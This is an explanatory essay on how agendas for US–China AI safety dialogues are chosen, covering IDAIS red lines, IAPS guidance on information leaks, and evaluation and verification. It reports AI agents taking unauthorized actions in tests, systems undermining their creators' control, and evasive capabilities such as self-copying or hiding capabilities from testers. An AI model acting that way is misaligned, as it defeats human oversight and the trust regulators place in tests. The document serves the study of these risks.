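# Choosing the Agenda for AI Safety Talks Between Rival States

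## What an agenda decides in talks between rivals

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through accident or misuse. The United States and China are among the leaders in building such systems, and for several years their scientists, scholars and former officials have met to discuss the dangers. The two governments joined in later, holding their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed later that year on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They then stopped discussing AI for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks. In September they agreed to set up an incident channel, through which one government can warn the other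 of a serious AI incident, and to hold the next exchange in November, The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Before any such meeting, someone decides what the participants will discuss, partly because time is limited and people who try to cover every possible harm from AI will treat each one superficially. The United States and China also disagree about many things besides AI safety, and some of those disputes can take up an entire meeting. Organizers therefore often decide in advance to keep certain subjects, called excluded topics, off the agenda.

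### Who sets the agenda

Only Track I talks, the official talks between governments, can commit a state to anything, and they produced the nuclear understanding of 2024. Each government can in effect veto the agenda. A member of the Biden administration recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave the American proposal to discuss AI "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. China agreed to talk only when it concluded that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking.

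Track II talks are unofficial talks between private citizens, such as scientists, scholars and former officials. Participants may know people in government but speak for themselves, and their agreements don't bind governments. The conveners choose the topics and usually rely on private money. For instance, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began in 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Participants can produce a shared vocabulary, a joint statement or a tested idea, and they can do it early. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits its dialogue with exploring emerging issues before governments had fully developed their positions. Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?*, suggested holding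 Track II talks before an official meeting to find out where the two countries disagree, and again afterwards to go over what the officials left unfinished.

Sources disagree about how much of this reaches governments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, credits Track II statements on misuse and loss of control with informing later official negotiations. The researcher Yaqi Li is more pessimistic in the China Focus essay, arguing that in the United States the people who attend these dialogues and the people who brief Congress on AI are largely separate groups.

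Track 1.5 talks are unofficial too, but some serving officials take part in a personal capacity. The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing in August 2026, brought together Chinese government agencies and think tanks and American participants including the New York-based Asia Society. The programme covered AI alongside political trust and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The format is attractive because officials hear the argument directly, but conveners presumably have to pick subjects that ministries will let their staff discuss.

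Some researchers would divide topics between official and Track II talks. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a set of Oxford recommendations, proposes that governments discuss national-security matters, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping them from non-state actors, and that Track II talks cover emerging or novel approaches.

### The topics that recur

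Seven subjects come up again and again, either as agenda items or as things to keep off the agenda.

- Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. A runaway system could hurt people in either country, whoever built it.
- Non-state misuse is harmful use of AI by criminals, terrorists or other actors that are not governments. Neither government gains when a terrorist gets help with a biological weapon, though they may differ over how freely companies should publish powerful models.
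- An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, usually run before release. Developers in both countries need good tests, yet a detailed account of one can show a rival how strong a model is.
- Verification means the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping a commitment. Rivals need it because they do not trust each other, and they resist it for the same reason.
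- Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly US limits on advanced AI chips for China. Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold China back, while Washington treats them as a matter of national security.
- Taiwan is the self-governing island that China claims as its own. China has suspended talks on unrelated subjects in protest at American dealings with it.
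- Military uses of AI run from cyberattack to the detection of submarines. Both countries fear that a malfunction could start a fight, and both want their own forces to be ahead.

### Four questions about a proposed topic

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives the fullest advice on choosing among such topics. This guide for organizers, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, mainly covers Track II meetings on catastrophic accidents, with American and Chinese participants. Few AI dialogues had taken place, so the advice is not based on a study of what worked in them. Guest, Aird and Heide drew instead on three earlier series or conferences, on Track II handbooks that deal mostly with violent conflict, and on their own experience, which they called limited for safety dialogues. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which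 convenes such dialogues.

Put together with what diplomats and Chinese scholars have written since, the advice comes down to four questions:

1. Do both sides stand to lose from the risk?
2. Can the participants discuss it without giving away secrets?
3. Are the right experts in the room?
4. Would the topic end the meeting, or discredit those who attend?

Chinese and American writers agree most readily that talks should cover risks that could harm both countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views AI Safety in China summarized in May 2026, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She preferred "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared", such as exchanges on evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, took a similar view in ChinaTalk in September 2026. He would begin with chemical,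 biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and with non-state actors, which experts also favored in a small poll he ran.

However, agreement on the words can hide disagreement about the loss. In July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such terms may refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology industry against foreigners. It is also unclear which risks Beijing takes seriously. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) described Chinese regulators as occupied mainly with politically sensitive content and predicted that proposals about loss of control would make little progress. By 10 September, AI Safety in China was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. An organizer who took the topic off the agenda in August might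 have put it back a few weeks later.

IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes two ways secrets can leak. Proliferation is the spread of knowledge that helps others build AI with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure is revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its offensive or dual-use AI is. Guest and colleagues worried about proliferation for three reasons: companies might refuse to let their people attend, faster progress would leave less time for safety work, and more actors would be able to build dangerous systems. They advised organizers to forbid sharing technical specifics and to keep the conversation on concepts.

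They also doubted that the danger was large, because a researcher who wants to share an insight can publish it, and one who wants to keep it secret will presumably do so at a dialogue too. This is a good reason not to worry much about deliberate sharing. It is a weaker reason not to worry about accidental sharing, and Guest and colleagues concede that safety and capability insights are hard to separate.

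Who issues the invitations partly determines whether the right experts attend. Track II conveners can pick individuals, while governments choose their own delegates for official talks. The IAPS guide, which assumes that most participants in a Track II meeting will have a technical background, advises organizers to put technical discussions on the agenda because technical problems more often have right answers that rivals can look for together. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the earlier official talks for China, with support from the science and industry ministries, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. The article adds that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while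 the Americans came to discuss national security and the governance of a technology. A detailed agenda item on model testing would not have suited the Chinese lead department or its purpose.

Sending engineers instead would not solve this. In both countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, and the people with authority lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Governments therefore have to choose the topic and the counterpart together. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan tried to match Chinese institutions to topics, but cautioned that outsiders can see only part of the turf wars among those institutions.

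The fourth question is about political damage, both to the talks themselves and to the participants afterwards. Guest and colleagues suggested spending little time on military applications because people tend to think of national security as a contest that one side must lose, and participants in that frame of mind stop thinking about accidents. After the talks, critics at home may accuse participants of consorting with an adversary, and officials may suspect them of running a private foreign policy. Something similar happened to the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms. According to the guide, the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of being accused of dealing with communist stooges, and the conferences lost credibility in the United States by taking money from Cyrus Eaton, whom many thought sympathetic to communism.

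Export controls are the topic usually proposed for exclusion on these grounds. People who want opposite things done about the controls can agree to keep them off the agenda. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP in May 2026 that leaving chips to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Kimmel would leave them to the existing economic channels. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also wants a narrow AI dialogue, but his reason is that Washington could then keep up maximum pressure on chips outside it.

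That agreement may be weaker than it looks. In 2024 Sun himself, with Zhang, wrote that it was contradictory for the United States to talk about AI while restricting China's technology, and that this was unlikely to build trust. The Chinese delegates will know about the controls whether or not the programme lists them. Some talks can also include chips. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that former officials and experts discussed semiconductors in Beijing in October 2025, and they still agreed on a text. However, their subject was the digital economy, where chips are hard to avoid. Guest and colleagues favour, on balance, setting the larger US–China disputes aside, but they call this a difficult trade-off because those disputes matter.

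A topic can do well on all four questions and still not be worth much. In August 2024 Brookings and Tsinghua published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. Both sides lose when they misunderstand each other, definitions give away no secrets, the experts were already there, and working on a glossary harms nobody's career. China Focus calls the result a modest contribution of the sort that survives political trouble, and notes that no mechanism carries the definitions into the work of the American standards agency. Verification is nearly the opposite, because it matters a great deal but raises more objections. A commentary on China-US Focus says that even parallel declarations by the two governments would raise the problem of checking compliance, so almost any serious agreement depends on verification. But verification also invites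 questions about secrets, and Kimmel expects China to hesitate over the transparency it requires. An organizer who picked the topic with the fewest objections would therefore choose the glossary over verification.

### What outsiders can see

Kimmel reported in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. The figure probably refers to series of meetings rather than individual meetings, since the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue alone has had 12 rounds.

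Most of what happens in these talks stays private. Many conveners use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The IAPS guide recommends the rule and suggests that organizers publish a summary afterwards and consider withholding some names from the public. When American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the governments' meeting in Geneva, the public learned of it because participants spoke to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The digital-economy dialogue was also off the record, but its conveners released the agreed text and a list of delegates.

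The main evidence comes from published statements, interviews and participants' accounts, which show what went onto an agenda better than what stayed off it. A joint statement contains what everyone present was willing to sign. It seldom mentions subjects that the organizers ruled out beforehand, or that somebody raised and the others declined to pursue. People who give interviews about a dialogue have usually worked on it for years and have reason to think well of it. Chinese participants have, on average, closer ties to their government than American participants do, which may limit what they can say. When one of them avoids a topic, outsiders can rarely tell whether he was following instructions or his own judgement.

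## Loss of control: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are Track II talks about catastrophic harm from AI. Participants have signed a public statement at each of the five meetings so far, so outsiders can follow how the agenda changed between October 2023 and April 2026. Four computer scientists started the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the IAPS guide for organizers, signed the first statement and now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the series.

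### Five meetings

The scientists first met on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, more than 20 scientists and governance experts came, and some of them signed the statement. CHAI, Russell's research center at Berkeley, published the text in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

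The signatories worried about convincing misinformation, terrorists who use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that escape human control, and even well-behaved systems that weaken existing institutions. They wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is stronger because it has no "may". Read literally, it means that AI will pose such a risk.

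The signatories asked governments to make developers register powerful models, including open-source copies. They also asked governments to monitor large data centers, track incidents and require independent audits. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for red lines, meaning AI behaviors or uses that should never be allowed. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately. The signatories did not say where the lines should be.

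Participants drew five red lines at the next meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, where Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing laureate, joined the group. They also went further on enforcement, saying that governments should immediately begin registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and that developers should have to prove their systems will not cross the lines. They proposed that countries get access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules good enough, which amounts to a trade sanction against any country that refused, including the United States and China.

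The third meeting, in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, was about institutions. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organizers' account, describes its aim as finding ways to keep anyone from breaching the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be getting close to a red line. A developer would do only limited testing below the threshold, but above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and monitoring would continue after release.

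The Venice signatories also proposed agreements under which each country's AI safety authority would register models, report incidents and prepare for disasters, and they asked for research on verification. A news report that Portside reprinted pointed out that such agreements would let governments tell each other about risks without making companies give proprietary information to competitors. The signatories replaced the earlier request for a third of research budgets with a vaguer one, for international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research.

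In Shanghai, on 22–25 July 2025, the participants concentrated on AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. According to the organizers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories gave examples of existing systems that undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for safety evaluations before and after release, verifiable global red lines with an international body to coordinate them, and research on systems that are safe by design. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase adds that they wanted people to be able to switch off the most advanced models at any time. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* (2025), much of this was familiar, but the signatories' view of the danger's timing had changed, since earlier signatories had placed it largely in the future.

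The statement from the London meeting of 17–19 April 2026 is instead almost entirely about non-state misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains it in both languages. The signatories predicted that people with minimal resources would acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. They asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, to test models for dangerous capabilities, and to delay releases if the results were concerning. They wanted a legal compact to support these measures because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. For biology, they recommended removing dangerous knowledge from the training data of models that anyone can download, and requiring screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

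The London statement mentions loss of control once, in its closing paragraph, as one of the later risks for which the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) also lists it last.

The signatories chose the new priority because it was urgent. They thought some damage from cyberattacks was already likely, and nothing in the text suggests that they took loss of control less seriously than before. But the change also brought them closer to what officials were ready to discuss, since non-state misuse was one of the topics that the experts in Kimmel's poll favored for government talks. It is unclear whether the organizers intended this. Either way, anyone who cites IDAIS as proof that rivals can sustain an agenda on loss of control has to explain why its founders spent most of their latest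 meeting on misuse by terrorists and criminals.

### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the five red lines. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and intended to add to it.

1. An AI system should have no ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
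2. No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

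Regulators need the rule on deception to enforce the others. If a model can hide its ability to copy itself during a test, a regulator cannot trust the result.

The wording on copying, cyberattacks and deception is strict because it covers what a system is able to do. A model that could copy itself without permission would violate the rule even if it never tried. The rule on power seeking covers only what a system does. By the Shanghai meeting, the organizers were describing red lines in general as actions that AI must never take. That standard is easier for developers to meet as models become more capable, because a developer whose model can write dangerous code can still promise that the model won't use it.

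Scientists from both sides could sign the list partly because of its wording. Each line restricts what AI systems may do and names no country or company, so signing it doesn't require Chinese scientists to criticize anyone in Beijing or American scientists to accuse a laboratory in San Francisco. The lines also concern what systems must never do in future, so neither side has to admit that it has already done something wrong. Both countries would also be exposed to the harm, since a system that copies itself across the internet is as much a problem for the government that licensed it as for the rival.

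The rest of the statement also has something for each side. The signatories wanted to prevent the spread of the most dangerous technologies, a goal that matches how American officials tend to think about advanced AI. In the same sentence, they said they wanted to ensure "broad access to the benefits of AI technologies". Chinese ministers regularly ask for this at international meetings, where they speak of closing the divide between countries with AI and those without.

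Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, Silicon UK reported. Two things made this agreement easier to reach. The meeting was about extreme risks from AI, so people who think such risks are fanciful would have had little reason to attend. The red lines also contain words such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently", so each signatory could supply their own threshold. The signatories knew this, and asked for methods of measurement to be developed before any system came close to a line.

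Some of the signatories worked for companies. The head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that develops large models, signed in Beijing, as did the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. They signed as individuals, but they had more to lose from mandatory registration and audits than academics did.

### Chips, Taiwan and armed forces

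The statements from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London don't mention Taiwan or export controls, and neither does the organizers' summary of the Shanghai statement. Chips come up once, in the Venice statement, where the signatories suggested that devices built into AI chips might one day help states check each other's claims. Otherwise the texts refer to hardware only indirectly, through data centers and thresholds of computing power.

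A drawback of leaving out export controls was that officials could interpret the proposals in conflicting ways. An American official could read the first half of the sentence about preventing the spread of dangerous technology while sharing the benefits as a defence of export controls, and a Chinese official could read the second half as a case against them. The signatories did not have to say which reading was right. A Chinese official might also regard American chips with built-in monitoring as another restriction on China, regardless of what the scientists in Venice intended. That proposal would work only if somebody settled who makes the chips and who may buy them.

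Military AI is also missing as a subject, although two of the Beijing red lines would restrict armed forces if governments took them literally. The rule on weapons refers to "actors" without exempting states, and the rule on cyberattacks does not exempt military commands. The London statement covered the same two dangers without restricting governments. Its signatories noted that states already have advanced cyberattack capabilities and asked only that these not spread to others.

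The two language versions also define non-state actors differently. A footnote in the English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorization. A private hacker who works for a government might count under the English definition but would not under the Chinese one. This may be a translation error, because the versions also give different figures for the stakes. The English mentions trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese mentions hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. But the two governments accuse each other of state-backed hacking, and two officials reading different versions could each believe that the other had agreed with him.

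None of these texts explains the omissions. The Venice statement comes closest to giving a reason. Its signatories asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from the wider competition over AI capabilities. Heide and his co-authors had given organizers similar advice in 2023. The Venice signatories also pointed out that trusted verification had let states make specific agreements in the past despite political tension. That supports the carve-out, but only for commitments that can be verified.

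### Is loss of control easy because it is remote?

A sceptic could say that rivals agree about loss of control because it is far off, nobody wants a machine that can't be switched off, and agreeing requires them to give up nothing. The scientists sign as individuals, and their signatures oblige neither government to do anything.

This was a reasonable objection in 2024. But if the topic were so easy to agree on, officials should have accepted it too. Instead, the Chinese delegation dismissed the idea of runaway AI when the governments met in Geneva that May, two months after the Beijing statement. Because the danger seemed remote, it was easier for scientists to agree on and for officials to ignore.

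Chinese leaders have since changed how they talk about control of AI. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, spoke publicly about such risks for the first time at the same conference, warning that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond what people can predict and control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) includes the aim to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China's AI regulator had flagged the risk by September.

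These remarks are meaningful because Chinese officials do not use a leader's phrases carelessly, but they are weaker evidence of policy. Concordia AI noted that Li's main messages in 2025 were much like those of the year before. The conference's action plan proposed risk testing and emergency response measures but named no public body to carry them out. MIRI, an American advocacy group, chose its quotations to show that China wants to coordinate, and a selection of less promising signals would give a different impression.

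Events have done more than speeches to make the risk seem close. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into outside computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Tsinghua scholar Dong (2026) discussed a report of 4 August in which Britain's AI Security Institute described 19 unauthorized actions by agents in controlled tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the institute knew of no harm. An unauthorized action in a test is less serious than a system that people cannot readily stop, but the topic became harder to dismiss as speculation once agents had gone beyond what their operators permitted.

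The incidents may also make the topic harder to discuss. The Beijing lines were comfortable to discuss because they concerned unnamed future systems, but the agents in the British report ran on models from two American companies. A Chinese participant can now raise loss of control by asking about American failures, as Dong did, and an American can reply by asking what Chinese developers have found in their tests and whether they would publish it. Both are good questions, but they require someone to answer for a particular company.

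The other half of the objection, that the topic commits nobody, has held up better. At Ditchley the signatories wanted operators to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. In Beijing they made damaging autonomous cyberattacks a red line. By April 2026 the London signatories were writing that some of the most advanced systems could carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks, and that AI was outperforming experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. The capabilities they described come close to the Beijing red lines and perhaps cross them, depending on what "serious" and "substantially" mean. The London signatories did not say whether anyone had crossed a line, and did not ask for a shutdown. They asked for testing, delayed release and checks on who uses the models. That may well be a more sensible policy, but the limits set in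 2024 had no visible effect when systems approached them.

### Influence and coincidence

The organizers have tried to reach governments, mostly China's. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organizers' own account, it names no official, and the officials could easily have said this out of politeness to a visiting Turing laureate. The Geneva delegation's attitude two months later suggests that the people who ran the official talks either didn't hear of this enthusiasm or weren't persuaded by it.

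In Shanghai the scientists again met senior officials after their technical discussions. Around the same time Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI thinks he likely raised loss of control with them, but the official summaries don't specify which risks came up. In Venice the scientists presented their proposals to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The organizers' accounts mention no comparable session with the US government, so there is even less evidence of influence in Washington.

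Some apparent influence is probably coincidence. China's Foreign Ministry issued its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, as MIRI records. The opening section, which China (2025) later submitted to a United Nations commission, sounds much like the Ditchley statement. It warns of risks that are hard to foresee and says the governance of AI bears on the fate of all humanity. But the scientists met in the middle of that month and published on the 31st, too late to have shaped a major diplomatic text. Shared wording also proves little. The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to "rein in reckless competition", and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in 2025 about "reckless competition among countries", but he could have found that phrase in many other places.

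There is better evidence that meetings of this kind changed what Chinese experts could say at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, traced the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It concluded that the presence of prominent Chinese scientists in international forums helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject, though one that ranked below economic growth. Its examples of such forums are the British summit of November 2023 and a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After the summit, well-connected Chinese experts set up a body that could take part in international discussions. IDAIS also brought senior Chinese scientists together with foreign ones and probably helped, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other forums.

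The closest match to the red lines is a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025. It pairs red lines with early-warning indicators, much as the Venice signatories had proposed. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI research that runs out of control, along with manipulation and collusion between systems. Power seeking is the only subject on the Beijing list without its own heading. The laboratory has also used the framework, including its red lines, to test 18 models.

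Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, and the laboratory helped host the Shanghai meeting, so influence is plausible. But Concordia AI describes the framework as similar to those of AI developers around the world, and the Venice signatories said they too were building on the companies' voluntary policies. The framework and the Venice statement may resemble each other because both drew on the same earlier documents.

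On 26 July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, led the release of revised safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. The new version added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from the most advanced AI, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site. Two CAICT officials had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the day before, but the statement can hardly have caused a revision that was ready the next afternoon. More likely, the same people had been thinking about the same risks for months, and earlier dialogues may have contributed to that.

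The idea of red lines has also spread beyond IDAIS. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 covers a much wider range of dangers, including mass unemployment and human rights violations.

The signatories twice asked developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. This was their most specific request of companies, and there is no sign that it has succeeded. Five more companies signed the revised Chinese commitments, bringing the total to 22. Concordia AI's list of what they promise covers safety teams, testing, data security, secure infrastructure, transparency about models, work on advanced risks and international exchange, but not a share of spending.

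## Evaluation and verification: which technical subjects rivals can share

The scientists who met in London in April 2026 wanted governments to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and in Venice two years earlier they had asked for research on verification. Rivals that work together on either subject have to exchange technical knowledge, but a researcher who explains how to test a model for a dangerous skill may also be explaining how to bring that skill out.

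Two works try to identify which technical subjects rivals can safely share. Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams wrote the IAPS brief on topics for Track II talks in May 2024. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four kinds of joint research.

### How a conversation leaks

The IAPS brief discusses how to prevent two kinds of leak, proliferation and unintended capabilities disclosure. Proliferation happens when a participant explains a technique and someone on the other side takes it home and uses it. A government might fear that its rival will use the technique to build weapons or become a stronger economic competitor.

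A participant may reveal his country's capabilities deliberately, perhaps to win the others' trust, or by accident. If an American mentions that his company has started testing its models for a particular kind of cyberattack, his Chinese listeners may infer, even without figures, that the company has a model good enough to be worth testing. A sudden tightening of safety measures can give the same impression. If one side keeps returning to bioweapons, the other may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that it has seen something alarming in its own models.

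A rival who learns of a weakness can target it, and one who knows what the other side has may act more boldly. It is less clear that disclosure makes countries race faster. The IAPS brief cites two formal models with different results. In the older model, the race is more dangerous when developers know more about their competitors. In the newer one, this is true only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Guest and Williams therefore relied mainly on the national-security reasons.

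### The IAPS list

IAPS nevertheless found many subjects that carry little risk of either leak, and grouped them under seven themes.

- Developers' own rules: lessons from risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), as well as new practices and the broader safety frameworks that companies adopt.
- National regulation: what each country has learned from regulating AI, and which risks a country can handle alone.
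- International governance: which risks need joint action, what institutions or agreements would help, and where to draw red lines.
- Non-proliferation: norms for publishing research, joint bodies modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and ways to share AI's benefits without spreading dangerous capabilities to third countries.
- The risks themselves: how a catastrophic accident or misuse could come about, and what recent safety research implies.
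- Technical safety methods: keeping AI systems safe when they interact, discouraging them from seeking power, and detecting abnormal behavior.
- Safety evaluations: rules that give auditors enough access and independence, and technical details of tests for evasive capabilities.

Evasive capabilities would help a system escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. IAPS separates them from offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a bioweapon, and includes technical details on its list only for the evasive kind. Evaluators often have to draw out a model's capabilities through careful prompting or extra training (fine-tuning), and no government wants to teach a rival how to draw out offensive ones. Guest and Williams found it harder to imagine how a rival could use evasive capabilities against another country.

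In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Getting out of a test environment and breaking into a company take much the same skills, so people who exchange detailed tests for one are partly exchanging tests for the other. Guest and Williams had noticed part of this problem. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, has worked on whether a system can copy itself, and they conceded that this work might help anyone who wants to build better agents.

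Nearly every item on the list also requires participants to keep to public information. IAPS acknowledges that some of these discussions would be more productive if people could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems. The safest meeting is therefore limited to publicly available papers. Participants would still benefit from learning which papers the other side takes seriously, but an organizer who follows the brief strictly should not expect many technical surprises.

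Guest and Williams did not try to settle how much usefulness to give up for secrecy. They left out the risk that attending a meeting makes people easier targets for spies, and they took no position on whether export controls against China belong on a Track II agenda. They also did not answer the complaint, which they attribute to some American policymakers, that Washington has to make concessions just to get Beijing to talk.

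### Learning from human feedback

Knowledge about safety can also make a model more useful. IAPS gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. This makes the model less likely to say something harmful, but it also makes the model better at following instructions and therefore more useful to a company or an army. If Americans taught the method to a rival, they would reduce the risk of an accident and help the rival build better systems, including offensive ones.

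This objection has merit, but researchers published the method it uses as an example in 2017. When Bucknall and colleagues make the same point about the method, they cite a 2023 paper by a team at Peking University. An American who explained the basic idea to Chinese scientists today would tell them nothing new. Developers presumably have unpublished knowledge of details such as how to choose and instruct the people who compare answers, or how to keep those people from preferring answers that are confident but wrong. IAPS counts techniques for improving human feedback among those that make models both safer and more capable. The objection holds for these details, but an organizer can leave them out and still keep the subject on the agenda.

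People who agree about all of this may still disagree about whether to share. Someone who mainly fears a runaway Chinese model will want Chinese developers to steer their models well, but someone who mainly fears what the Chinese army would do with a well-steered model will not. IAPS leaves this open and recommends starting with safety methods that add little to performance. Examples include methods that keep a system from acquiring power, which may make it less capable, and detectors of abnormal behavior, whose false alarms can slow a system down.

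Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Few AI safety methods can be shared while revealing so little about the systems they protect.

Even a pure safeguard can be used in ways that the country sharing it dislikes. China requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values, which few Americans would regard as preventing misuse. A filter that an American shares to block advice on weapons might also block political speech, and IAPS advises considering this risk before sharing a filter.

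### Four risks and four technical areas

Bucknall and colleagues considered joint research as well as talk, and people who build something together have more ways to harm each other. They looked at four risks:

1. Joint safety work could advance the most capable AI in the world, including its harmful capabilities. A country that wanted those gains for itself would object, and so would one that thought nobody should have them.
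2. The work could help a rival catch up with the leader, even if it added nothing to what the leader already knew.
3. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate how much damage AI cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in depth.
4. It could give someone an opportunity for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in software that both sides use.

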